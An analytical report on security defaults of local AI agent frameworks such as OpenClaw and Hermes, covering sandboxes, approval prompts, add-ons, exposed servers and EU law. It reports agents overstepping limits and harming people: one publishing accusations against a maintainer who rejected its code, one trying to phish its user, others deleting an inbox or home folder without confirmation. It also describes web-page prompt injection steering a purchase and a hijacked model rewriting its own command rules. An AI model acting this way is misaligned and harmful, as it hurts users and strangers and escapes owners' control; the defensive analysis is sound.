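With the sandbox on, OpenClaw normally runs commands and file tools inside a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same computer. The container starts with no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder or the user's other files. The Gateway runs outside the container. OpenClaw warns that the sandbox "is not a perfect security boundary", but a hijacked agent in such a container would have no photos to delete and no way to send data out with a command.

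To turn on the sandbox, the user needs Docker, and anyone who installed OpenClaw through the usual package manager also has to build the container's image by pasting in a block of commands. OpenClaw won't run sandboxed tools until the image exists, which is safer than running them on the computer without warning. But for a user who gets stuck, turning the sandbox off is an obvious way to get the agent working again.

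The guide's shortest example configuration sets the sandbox to `non-main`, which covers every session except the agent's main one. A buyer who copies the example and types the supplement request into the main session gets no sandbox for that request. Setting the sandbox to `all` covers every session.

The sandbox protects files better than it protects money. OpenClaw can run a separate browser in a container with its own profile, so an agent hijacked through the hidden line shouldn't have access to the address and card saved in the buyer's everyday browser. But the agent needs an account or a card to order anything, and once the buyer signs in to a shop in the sandboxed browser, a hijacked agent can use that account.

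The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the user's own computer, covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Holloran (2026) argues in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that containing an agent requires limits on both files and the network, and that users must also keep secrets out of its reach. By that standard, turning on a sandbox is not enough if the user leaves a password file inside it.

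### A warning that most local users would trigger

OpenClaw advises users to keep small models off the web. In August 2026, it also documented that its security audit, a command that reviews the user's settings, warns about small models that have web or browser tools and no sandbox.

The audit counts any model with up to 300 billion parameters as small, and the Qwen model in NVIDIA's guide has 27 billion. Nearly every model that fits on a home computer falls under the limit, so the warning applies to almost anyone who runs a fully local web agent without a sandbox.

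OpenClaw's security audit only warns about the risk of running a small model. *Security audit checks*, from early December 2026, rates this risk "critical" or "info", depending on the settings, and offers no automatic fix. The audit's repair option tightens file permissions and group chat rules but doesn't disable any tools. The user also has to know that the audit exists and run it. In Mohammed's October test, the audit flagged a small model with web access and no sandbox as critical, but the agent kept working.

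OpenClaw likewise describes its separate check for outdated models as a "soft warning, not a hard block". The audit can also warn about full command access, which is OpenClaw's default. According to the May guide, this warning describes a broad security posture and does not prove there is a bug.

OpenClaw encourages people to run models locally, and its guided installation recommends a local model. *Safer Than YOLO*, an OpenClaw blog post online by the end of May 2026, suggests keeping the agent on local models "for normal work" and sending commands that need a decision to a stronger hosted model such as GPT-5.5. Normal work includes reading web pages, and hidden instructions reach the agent through those pages. The stronger model receives only the commands that nobody has approved in advance, so it would never receive the supplement order.

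Using a hosted reviewer also reduces privacy somewhat, because OpenClaw sends it the command, its arguments and the folder where the command would run. If the user names no reviewer, the model that runs the agent also reviews its commands. Even then, the reviewer receives a short description of the command without the web page that prompted it, so an instruction on the page can't address the reviewer directly unless the attacker gets some text into the command. A weak model may still misjudge what a command does.

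The installer could run the audit's check when it recommends a model. It could then leave the web tools off, or set up the sandbox, before the first conversation.

### Other products start from stricter settings

Hermes Agent offers a workable alternative to OpenClaw's default. As of November 2026, it compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a whole folder or changing system settings. If a command matches, Hermes makes a second call to a language model to assess the risk. The model approves low-risk commands and refuses clearly dangerous ones, and Hermes asks the user about the rest. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command. Hermes also keeps a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the entire disk, that it will not run even if the user has approved them.

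This leaves some large gaps. Commands that match no pattern run without review. The agent can also write and run a script that deletes files without using any command that matches Hermes's patterns. On messaging services, Hermes prompts the user about the whole script before running it. In a local session, where the user has typed the request and is there to answer prompts, Hermes doesn't do this, and the script's file operations run without notice. The supplement request is an example of such a session, since the buyer types it and the agent reads the false page while carrying it out.

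Claude Code now starts most sessions in a mode called "auto", as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. Like OpenClaw's mode of the same name, it reviews the model's riskier actions before they run, without asking the user about each one. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a commercial service built on OpenClaw in which the agent can't run any commands until the customer lists the permitted ones. Kilo's choice is significant because it uses the same underlying software but has paying customers who would hold it to account if an agent did damage.

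By July 2026, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended `auto` as the default for coding agents, but the actual default was still `full` in November.

### What the projects don't count as flaws

Both projects publish rules about which security reports they will treat as vulnerabilities in their software. The rules are mainly for sorting reports, and OpenClaw complains that it gets many from automated scanners that flag theoretical problems. But the rules also show where each project thinks its responsibility ends.

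Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, in a copy from July 2026, names the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. It says, "Nothing inside the agent process constitutes containment," and that includes the approval prompts. For an agent that reads the open web, the supported set-up is to run the whole program inside a sandbox, either Hermes's own Docker container or NVIDIA's OpenShell. The policy says that people who run the default local set-up with content they don't control are "operating outside the supported security posture".

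Hermes runs commands directly on the user's computer by default, and a new installation can search the web immediately. A consumer who installs Hermes and changes nothing is therefore outside the supported set-up from the first search. Moving commands into a container doesn't fix this, because add-ons and the tool that runs the agent's scripts still run outside it.

The policy seems to have hardened during 2026. An April copy of Nous Research's policy stated that the system protects its operator "from LLM actions". In May, an analysis by Open Agent AI Security (2026) cited the newer rule about the operating system, but also found that Hermes's other controls, such as its list of forbidden commands, did function. Nous Research's official guide, *Secure Hermes on a work machine*, takes the same position as the newer rule. It says that rules forbidding particular commands guard against an "honest-but-wrong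 agent", and that anyone who needs containment should use an isolated set-up.

OpenClaw's rules are similar. As of September 2026, the maintainers close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or the sandbox. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security policy excluded prompt injection altogether.

OpenClaw lets an agent change some of its own settings and uses a guard in the code to protect the dangerous ones. The guard relied on a list of forbidden settings, but the software gained new settings faster than anyone updated the list. OSV's published advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that a hijacked model could therefore make lasting changes, for example to the rules for running commands. The May 2026 guide describes the opposite design, in which the agent can change only settings on a short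 approved list and new settings are protected by default.

In the supplement order, the buyer gave the agent a browser, the page misled the model, and the agent used the browser to buy from the wrong shop. Nothing bypassed a login, policy or sandbox. Under either project's rules, the framework did what the buyer had allowed, and the maintainers are not obliged to fix it.

Because a vulnerability report must show that an attack got past a barrier, fewer attacks count as flaws when a default installation has fewer barriers. Suppose a web page gets an OpenClaw agent to delete the user's files. That is a vulnerability if the attack escaped the sandbox, but if the sandbox was off, as it is by default, the same loss is an expected result of the settings. OpenClaw's policy describes running commands on the user's machine as "expected" under its model, which assumes one trusted operator.

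Outside bodies don't always accept a developer's view of what counts as a vulnerability. Hermes has a scanner called Skills Guard, which checks add-ons for hidden instructions, and Nous Research doesn't treat ways around it as vulnerabilities. In July 2026 a public database listed one anyway, with a severity of 7.3 out of 10 on one common scale (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026)). Nous Research welcomes such reports as ordinary bug reports, but doesn't handle them privately or publish a security notice.

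### Consent for connected tools

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. Someone who wants an agent to read a calendar or order groceries can add an MCP server, a small program that offers those functions. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification require the program that runs the agent to get the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool. According to the specification, the protocol can't enforce this requirement, so the duty falls on framework developers.

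OpenClaw and Hermes both ask for the user's consent to some actions, and both let that consent apply broadly. In some OpenClaw set-ups, a user asked to approve an MCP tool can choose "Allow Always". As of November 2026, that permission covers one tool on one server for one agent, but with any arguments. A user who permanently approves a grocery server's "place order" tool while buying milk has also approved a later order for 50 bottles of another product.

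Hermes lets the user mark an MCP server as untrusted, and then asks before using any tool on that server that can change something. The user can also give a server a spending limit, and Hermes asks before making a call that would exceed it. Turning off approvals removes the prompts for untrusted servers but not the spending prompts, because Nous Research regards the limit as a budget that the user has set. A spending limit is probably the more useful kind of consent for purchases, because people stop reading prompts that appear all day, and a limit of 30 dollars would prompt them only when spending is unusual.

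### Who checks the add-ons

An add-on can bypass all the restrictions described so far. OpenClaw and Hermes users can install skills, which are folders of instructions and often scripts that show an agent how to do a task, and plugins, which extend the framework itself. Both frameworks run plugins inside their own process, with the same access to passwords and tools as the framework.

Hermes and OpenClaw leave the final check to the user. Nous Research describes the boundary for third-party skills and plugins as "operator review before install". It says reviewing a skill means reading its Python code as well as its description, because the code runs as soon as Hermes loads the skill. Very few consumers can do that. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy is similar for plugins, and requires a vulnerability report to show more than malicious behaviour by a plugin the user chose to install and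 trust.

In May 2026, OpenClaw automatically scanned each plugin for dangerous code before installing or updating it and blocked the installation if it found something critical. Skills got less scrutiny. As of December, the audit examines the code of installed skills only when the user asks for a "deep" check, which reads up to 500 files per skill and skips any larger than 1 MiB.

The installer can have flaws too. GitLab's collection of OpenClaw advisories includes one for a flaw that let a skill choose a download folder outside its assigned area and so write files elsewhere on the computer.

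Scanners also give conflicting verdicts. The add-on directory skills.sh displays verdicts from outside security companies. For one skill about Hermes Agent, it shows a risk score of 0.90 and a warning that the standard installation command downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *hermes-agent* (2026) identifies the same kind of command in a similar skill, treats it as the normal way to install the program, and rates the skill safe. Both descriptions of the command are accurate, but the conflicting ratings give a consumer little help in deciding whether to install either skill.

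OpenClaw commits to more on its trust page than in its documentation. It includes ClawHub and the skills on it in a security programme in which "nothing is out of scope". It also lists integrity checks for skills among its engineering goals, and these were still a goal as of May 2026. A directory is a good place for such checks because each skill passes through it before reaching thousands of households, and a bad one can be removed there for everybody.

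### Whether the maintainers' defence holds

The maintainers can reasonably argue that people who give software away can't be expected to staff a safety department, and that a long list of duties might lead some of them to stop publishing. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy described the project as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for reports. By May 2026, though, OpenClaw had a named head of security and a seven-day target for fixing critical flaws. The argument also fits Hermes less well, because a company develops it. OpenClaw has already built a sandbox and a reviewed mode, so the work of building them is no longer a reason to leave them off. The remaining obstacle is support, because every user whose Docker installation fails will ask for help.

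In the blog post about the `auto` mode, the maintainers also say that OpenClaw "should protect people without taking away operator choice". That is a good reason to keep the `full` setting available, but it gives little reason to prefer one default over another for new users, because owners can change a strict default as easily as a loose one. With a strict default, an owner who turns approvals off has at least learned that they exist.

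OpenClaw's maintainers say that no defence against injection is complete, and they call OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment". Tests of models and guards confirm the point about injection. But if any model can be fooled, limits that don't depend on the model matter more, and OpenClaw leaves those off. Nous Research reasons that the operating system should enforce such limits, but its default setup doesn't do this.

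The best argument against stricter defaults is that approval prompts work badly. Holloran describes a developer who, by the fortieth request in an afternoon to run the same harmless test, clicks "yes" by reflex and approves the one dangerous request the same way. Asking about everything by default could therefore annoy every user and protect few of them. Hermes partly addresses this with a command that reviews past approvals and suggests which to make permanent, leaving out destructive ones such as deleting folders. With fewer prompts to answer, users should read a larger share of them.

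Consumers who want a web agent may not need it to run commands on their computer. An agent can research a supplement and order a bottle by searching, reading pages and using a browser. A default that blocked commands until the user enabled them would still allow all of this, without requiring Docker or producing prompts. Programmers would have to change one setting, but they are the users best able to find it.

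Agent frameworks are increasingly reaching people who won't look for security settings. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a simpler installation that postpones the complicated settings and a browser app that resembles ChatGPT. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the release also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. When installing an agent took an evening of editing configuration files, its makers could assume that users roughly understood what they were running, but that assumption gets weaker as installation gets easier.

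Blocking commands would not protect the purchase itself. To do that, a framework would need to pause before the agent sends money or personal details, show the user the shop's name and the amount, and wait for approval. Hermes comes close, but its card prompt covers only cards stored in Hermes, and its spending limits cover only servers for which the user has declared a limit. Neither applies when an agent uses a card already saved in a shop's account.

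## What users control and how well they carry the burden

Model releasers, search companies and framework developers all leave decisions to the person who installs the agent. The user has to make some of these decisions because no one else knows which accounts matter, who shares the computer and how much harm a mistake could do.

### Choosing a model, connecting accounts and accepting warnings

Local users choose the model, and can pick a version modified not to refuse requests. OpenClaw's README repeats the project's advice to use a strong model, which home hardware often can't run. *OpenClaw Security Hardening* (2026), an April guide for home users, recommends a local Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which is small enough to trigger the audit's warning about using web tools without a sandbox. The guide also covers sandboxing, so users who follow all of it should avoid the warning,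 but those who copy only the choice of model will still trigger it.

The choice of model made a difference in ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, where the tester's model caught the attack on the first try but a cheaper one in the same set-up protected less reliably.

The user also decides what the agent can reach. Will Knight, a reporter at WIRED, gave an OpenClaw agent a browser and access to email, Slack and Discord, according to ClawdBytes (2026). It did research, bought groceries and screened email. Then Knight removed its guardrails, and the agent tried to phish him. Knight was experimenting and knew what he had changed, but Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that users can give OpenClaw more authority than they realise.

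Even careful users can fail to restrict an agent's access. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes how its writer put OpenClaw on a separate Mac mini, under a separate account with no administrator rights, and later found that macOS was still giving the agent access to personal files.

Users must also decide which warnings to accept. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* puts the security disclaimer before the other set-up steps, so users accept the risks before they choose a model or connect an account, the two choices that largely determine those risks.

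### Deciding whether to update

Version 2026.2.22 of OpenClaw, released in February 2026, added an automatic updater but left it off by default (OpenClaw, 2026). Anyone who hasn't turned it on has to notice each security fix and install it.

On 25 February, Ollama released a fix for a flaw that let strangers read a server's memory, including passwords for other services and other people's conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the release notes did not mark it as a security update. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 5 May, so for about ten weeks even users who read every release note had no particular reason to install the fix quickly.

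Updating can also cause problems. In April, security researchers published flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that could let an attacker run code without the user noticing. A later release of OpenClaw began letting agents with the relevant tools read the conversations of other agents on the same Gateway, including those of other users, if certain settings were left blank. The release notes advised people to review their settings before upgrading. Installing every update promptly is still the best rule for most households, but a family that followed it here could have lost some privacy between its members.

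### How many installations strangers can reach

A home agent doesn't need to accept connections from the internet, because it makes outgoing connections to websites and its owner can control it from the same computer. Some installations accept incoming connections anyway, and security companies find these by scanning the internet for features such as the title or icon of the control page.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted pages with a matching title. SecurityScorecard, a security rating company, matched icons, security certificates and domain names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a critical review of its work. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported the company's higher count a few days later. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines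 Did Not* (2026) used Censys data from the end of March. For Ollama, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* combined 293 days of scans.

| Date in 2026 | Software | Source of the count | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | OpenClaw | Censys | 21,639 |
| 9 February | OpenClaw | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | OpenClaw | SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
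| 31 March | OpenClaw | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 63,070 |
| January, covering the previous 293 days | Ollama | SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 |
| May | Ollama | Cyera's estimate, reported by NewMaxx | About 300,000 |

CyberDesserts attributes the fall between February and the end of March to owners who patched their software or closed the connection after bad publicity. That is plausible, but its query counted only installations that Censys had scanned since 30 March, which may account for some of the drop. The March count also casts doubt on *ASTELD*'s figure of roughly 500,000 reachable installations that month. *ASTELD* gives about the same number for all running installations in April, so it may have confused reachable installations with running ones.

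Censys found that most of the OpenClaw control pages strangers could reach still required a token, which works like a password. However, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of the installations it observed were vulnerable to attacks that let an outsider run code on the machine. The attacker would then have whatever access the agent had.

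Many owners were behind on updates. The project changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw by the end of that week, yet in SecurityScorecard's February scan 78% of the exposed control pages still showed one of the old names. The delay mattered, though two weeks is not long for home software, because version 2026.1.29 had fixed three serious flaws for which attack code was already public.

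These OpenClaw counts are weak evidence about home use. In the February scan, 45% of the exposed installations were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers. About half of those in the March count were on three Chinese cloud companies' servers. A home router normally blocks incoming connections unless someone opens a path through it, so a typical supplement buyer with OpenClaw on a laptop would not appear in any of these scans.

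The Ollama count probably includes more households. SentinelLABS places 56% of the servers on fixed-line networks, a category that includes home internet providers, though under a different grouping only 32% are on telecom and residential networks. The total covers every server seen over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Home internet addresses sometimes change, so one computer may have been counted more than once.

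SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the Ollama servers advertised tool calling. This label means that a model can write a tool call, but Ollama relies on other software to execute it, and the scans cannot show whether any was connected. SentinelLABS therefore reads too much into the label when it treats it as a sign that the servers could act on other systems.

### Whether OpenClaw listened to the whole network by default

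OpenClaw's developers bear much of the blame for these exposures if it accepted outside connections by default, but more of it falls on users if they had to change a setting. A Cloud Security Alliance paper says that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default, so it accepted connections from other machines. SecurityScorecard said the same in February. But the project's documentation says that a regular installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

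The project's code and documentation provide most of the answer, which depends on whether the user installed the program directly or ran it in a Docker container.

| Version or date | Installed directly | In a Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.21 (January) | Same computer only | Not established |
| 2026.2.6-3 (February) | Same computer only | All interfaces with the project's Docker Compose file |
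| March 2026 | Same computer only | All interfaces with the project's set-up script; inside the container only if the user ran the image without it |
| Current documentation | Same computer only | All interfaces, unless the user chooses otherwise |

The Cloud Security Alliance's statement is wrong for direct installations from January 2026 onwards. Clawdbot's *fix* (2026), a code change from that month, already gives local-only as the default, though earlier versions may have been less restrictive. The statement is right for people who used the project's Docker script. OpenClaw's *fix* explains that the script set the agent to listen on all interfaces so that the user's browser, outside the container, could reach it. The image on its own, however, listened only within its container, and OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat (#28001)* notes that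 the user's browser therefore could not reach it in an ordinary Docker set-up.

OpenClaw still required a password when it was set to listen on all network interfaces. Its *Gateway CLI* (2026), from 22 January, already says that the program blocks outside connections if the user hasn't set up a login. The developers tightened that check four days later.

The January code change also shows how someone could have exposed a direct installation by accident. One set-up menu had listed an "auto" option first and the local-only option third. For anyone without Tailscale, a service that links a person's own devices in a private network, "auto" meant all interfaces, so picking the first item would have given them the riskier setting even though the documented default was safe. The change moved the local-only option to the top and made "auto" try it first.

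Parts of the software other than the Gateway also had weaknesses. Before version 2026.2.12, the relay for OpenClaw's Chrome extension could accept outside connections if the user had entered a certain kind of address, according to *CVE-2026-28395* in NVD, the American government's database of software flaws. According to Clawdbot's *docs* (2026), a bot on a service such as Telegram could take messages from anyone before version 2026.1.8 if its owner had not listed who was allowed to write to it.

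OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that a firewall rule that protects the rest of the machine may not cover an agent in a Docker container, because traffic to the container takes a different route from traffic to ordinary programs. Some advice is also wrong. Remote OpenClaw, a third-party site, says OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default and tells readers to keep that setting unless they have a reason to change it.

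A person who installed OpenClaw directly, kept the local-only setting and then opened it to the internet made the decisive choice. A person who ran the official Docker script on a rented server made only part of that choice, because the script had already set OpenClaw to accept connections from other machines. The project had a sound technical reason for that setting on a home computer, which is usually behind a router. On a server with a public address, the same script could make the control page reachable by anyone on the internet.

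### What an agent did on one Mac mini

Mohammed's October 2026 test concerned a different danger, what an agent can do at its own user's request. The test used OpenClaw 2026.9.3 and a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its work folder, and could also run commands on the computer itself.

This is one person's test on one machine, and ClawBeat's account of it is an AI-generated summary. OpenClaw's audit flagged an even smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, as the default, although the agent in the test was using the larger one. Either Mohammed switched models without changing the default, or the summary confuses the two. The test also doesn't show how often an agent would touch such files unasked.

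OpenClaw allowed the agent to work outside its work folder. It calls that folder a "workspace", and a user could reasonably take that word to mean that the agent stays inside it.

A stronger model would not remove the danger. In July, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6, a hosted model, had deleted users' files through Codex. According to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, this happened most often when users turned on full access and ran Codex without a sandbox. The model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

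### How people respond to approval prompts

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes watching the agent quickly delete an inbox, failing to stop it from a phone, and running to the Mac mini to shut it down. No code enforced the instruction, so the agent could act without confirmation. If someone who studies how AI systems go wrong relied on an instruction alone, it is hard to expect better from people who don't know the difference between instructing a model and restricting it in code.

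Where code does enforce approval, people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. They may still be reading the prompts, since most of the requests are probably harmless and an attentive person would accept those too. But when almost every prompt deserves a "yes", people get into the habit of accepting, like the developer in Holloran's example who clicks by reflex.

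In a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance. That can work for a programmer at a screen, but it works less well for someone who sends a request from a phone and then puts the phone away, as many OpenClaw users do.

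Older research on web browsers suggests that a warning's design matters as much as the person reading it. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked past 33%. The two browsers' users may have differed, but the warnings did too, and Firefox required more steps to continue. In both browsers, users clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware warnings. People stop for rare warnings that name a serious danger, which favours having an agent pause before purchases over having it prompt for every command.

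### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In most of these cases the person who set up the agent bore the loss, but in February 2026 an agent targeted a stranger. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts, turned down a code change from an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and gatekeeping.

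Nobody traced the person behind the agent. About a week later, somebody who claimed to run it contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Most of what Shambaugh could report about the set-up came from this person, who described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The agent switched between models from several providers, so no single company could follow everything it did.

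The case shows that provider-side safeguards can fail when an operator spreads the work among several companies. It doesn't show what happens when a local model goes wrong, because the agent's models were apparently hosted. The virtual machine kept the operator's private files away from the agent, but it didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish blog posts.

The agent's standing instructions, which the operator later shared, encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. It is unclear how much of that text the operator wrote, since an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions. The operator also left the agent running for days after the post appeared. The operator described this as carelessness, but nobody has been able to verify that, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same.

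A fully local model would have made tracing harder still. No model company would have had an account to look up, leaving only the code-hosting site, the blog's host and the operator's internet provider as leads. SentinelLABS met a similar problem with exposed Ollama servers. It could not classify 16% to 19% of its network records, depending on the method. It also points out that a server in someone's home may be open to attackers but out of reach for security teams, who have no legal authority over it.

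An agent that buys things is much easier to trace than one that only writes. A supplement order, for example, includes a name, a delivery address and a card number. An agent that only writes can use free accounts that reveal almost nothing about its owner.

### Misuse, carelessness and reasonable reliance

The evidence suggests that users whose agents cause trouble behave in several different ways, though people discussing user responsibility often treat them all as the same kind of person.

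| Conduct | Evidence | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | At least 201 exposed Ollama servers used standard prompts that remove safety guardrails | Some owners may have lawful reasons, and most prompts were not visible |
| Carelessness | Owners opened Ollama to the internet, although it accepts only local connections by default | Some may have followed a bad guide |
| Reasonable reliance on a default | OpenClaw runs commands without approval, and its Docker script listens on all interfaces | The documentation describes both |
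| No decision at all | Attackers installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent | The owners had installed another AI tool |

The 201 servers are about 0.1% of the Ollama total. Serious offenders have no reason to leave their servers open to a scanner, so the scans are almost no help in estimating how common deliberate misuse is. They are much better evidence of carelessness, because a direct installation of Ollama doesn't let strangers connect until somebody changes a setting.

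Reliance on defaults is harder to judge from outside. A scan can find an exposed control page, but it can't show whether the user ignored a warning or ran the official script. In Constantinescu's report, SecurityScorecard blames "convenience-first" settings, while the company's critics blame outdated versions and user error. Both are partly right about the Docker installations.

The people in the last row of the table are not users in any useful sense. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack began with a prompt injection against Cline, an AI coding assistant, and ended with OpenClaw running on the victims' machines with full system access. Advice to configure OpenClaw more carefully would not have helped them.

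In most of the incidents with a known cause, people were trying to use their agents sensibly. Yue asked for confirmation, and the McEachen writer bought a separate computer. These cases show that being careful is not enough without technical knowledge that few consumers have. They aren't evidence that most users are careful, because such cases are more likely to reach the press or a blog than cases of neglect.

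### The case for leaving decisions to users

People are allowed to delete their own files, read bad advice and install badly written software on a computer they own. An agent that stays within the household's own accounts poses the same kind of risk. To protect people from these mistakes, a company has to observe what they do, and many people run local models to avoid being observed.

Only users are well placed to weigh the gains against the risks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who found serious flaws in the software, told 404 Media that there will always be a trade-off between what an agent can do and how dangerous it is. Someone who can't use a keyboard easily may gain a great deal from letting an agent run commands freely, while someone who wants a weekly news summary would gain almost nothing from it.

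Users also respond to information. If CyberDesserts is even partly right about the fall in exposed installations, tens of thousands of owners closed a connection within weeks of reading that it was dangerous, though no regulator or company made them. Users' freedom to experiment also helps other people. Mohammed could test what OpenClaw would do to files outside its workspace and publish the result without asking a provider for permission.

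The argument depends on people knowing what they have chosen, so it doesn't justify listing the riskiest option first in a menu, leaving a security fix out of the release notes, or describing stricter settings on a trust page than the software has. In all three cases, better information would increase a user's freedom. Protection also doesn't always reduce choice. A Docker guide shows how to run OpenClaw in a sandbox with a local model using about two commands, and an owner who dislikes the result can leave the sandbox.

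Autonomy is a much weaker defence once other people can be hurt. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use an exposed Ollama server to write spam and phishing messages at the owner's expense, and can make their traffic look as if it comes from an ordinary home. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard expects somebody to build exposed agents into a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers under attackers' control. The recipients of those messages never agreed to the owner's settings, and neither did Shambaugh. An owner can fairly claim the right to risk a home folder, but not the right to let an unsupervised agent publish accusations about strangers.

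## What the law assigns to each party

A law can require someone to prevent a harm or make someone pay for it afterwards. A regulator can enforce a preventive duty, such as testing a product or building in a safeguard, before anyone gets hurt. To get compensation under a liability law, the injured person must find a defendant and prove a case. The European Union has recent laws of both kinds that could apply to a local web agent. Most of them cover only people who supply something commercially, which excludes many of the people involved in a home set-up.

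### Providers, deployers and people at home under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as Qwen, and another for AI systems, the products built on them. It doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have both the model and the agent to supervise, and the two may have different providers with different duties. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats agents as covered by the existing definitions, but calls the Commission's thinking on them "only preliminary".

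Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the relevant part of the Act as amended in July 2026. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. That definition excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) separately exempts them from deployers' obligations. The supplement buyer therefore has no duties as a deployer, but someone who uses the same agent to answer customers of a small online shop has them.

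The exclusion covers home users as deployers but not as providers. Under the Act, supplying a system "for own use" counts as putting it into service, so a regulator could argue that a person who assembles an agent at home becomes its provider. Judging from the Act's wording, that argument would probably fail, because a provider must also act under its own name or trademark.

OpenClaw's status is harder to determine. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output, and a framework that comes without a model arguably doesn't. Even if OpenClaw is an AI system, the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

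The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordering vitamins is not a high-risk use. However, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under draft Commission guidance, a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. A framework developer could probably avoid this by adding a disclaimer to its documentation that excludes those uses, but the disclaimer wouldn't give users any extra protection.

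### What releasers of open models still owe

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The duties depend on the licence and whether the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the whole EU market. The table combines the amended articles in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* with the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

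| Duty of the releaser | Ordinary closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
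| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Neither of the duties that remain for an ordinary open model protects the supplement buyer. The exemption also removes the duty to give other developers documentation, which might have helped the buyer indirectly. That documentation has to cover acceptable uses, integration requirements and the tools a model needs, all of which model cards often leave out.

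To qualify for the exemption, a releaser must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The releaser also can't charge for it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a model is disqualified if its licence requires payment for commercial use, or if users must provide personal data for access, unless that data is collected strictly for security. Apache 2.0 and MIT meet the licence condition, but a custom licence with its own restrictions, such as Llama's, is less certain to qualify.

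The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

By this estimate, a model with 27 billion parameters crosses the threshold only if its developer trains it on more than about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that many would take roughly 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Most models that fit on a home computer are therefore probably below the threshold, while some of the largest open models may be above it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding.

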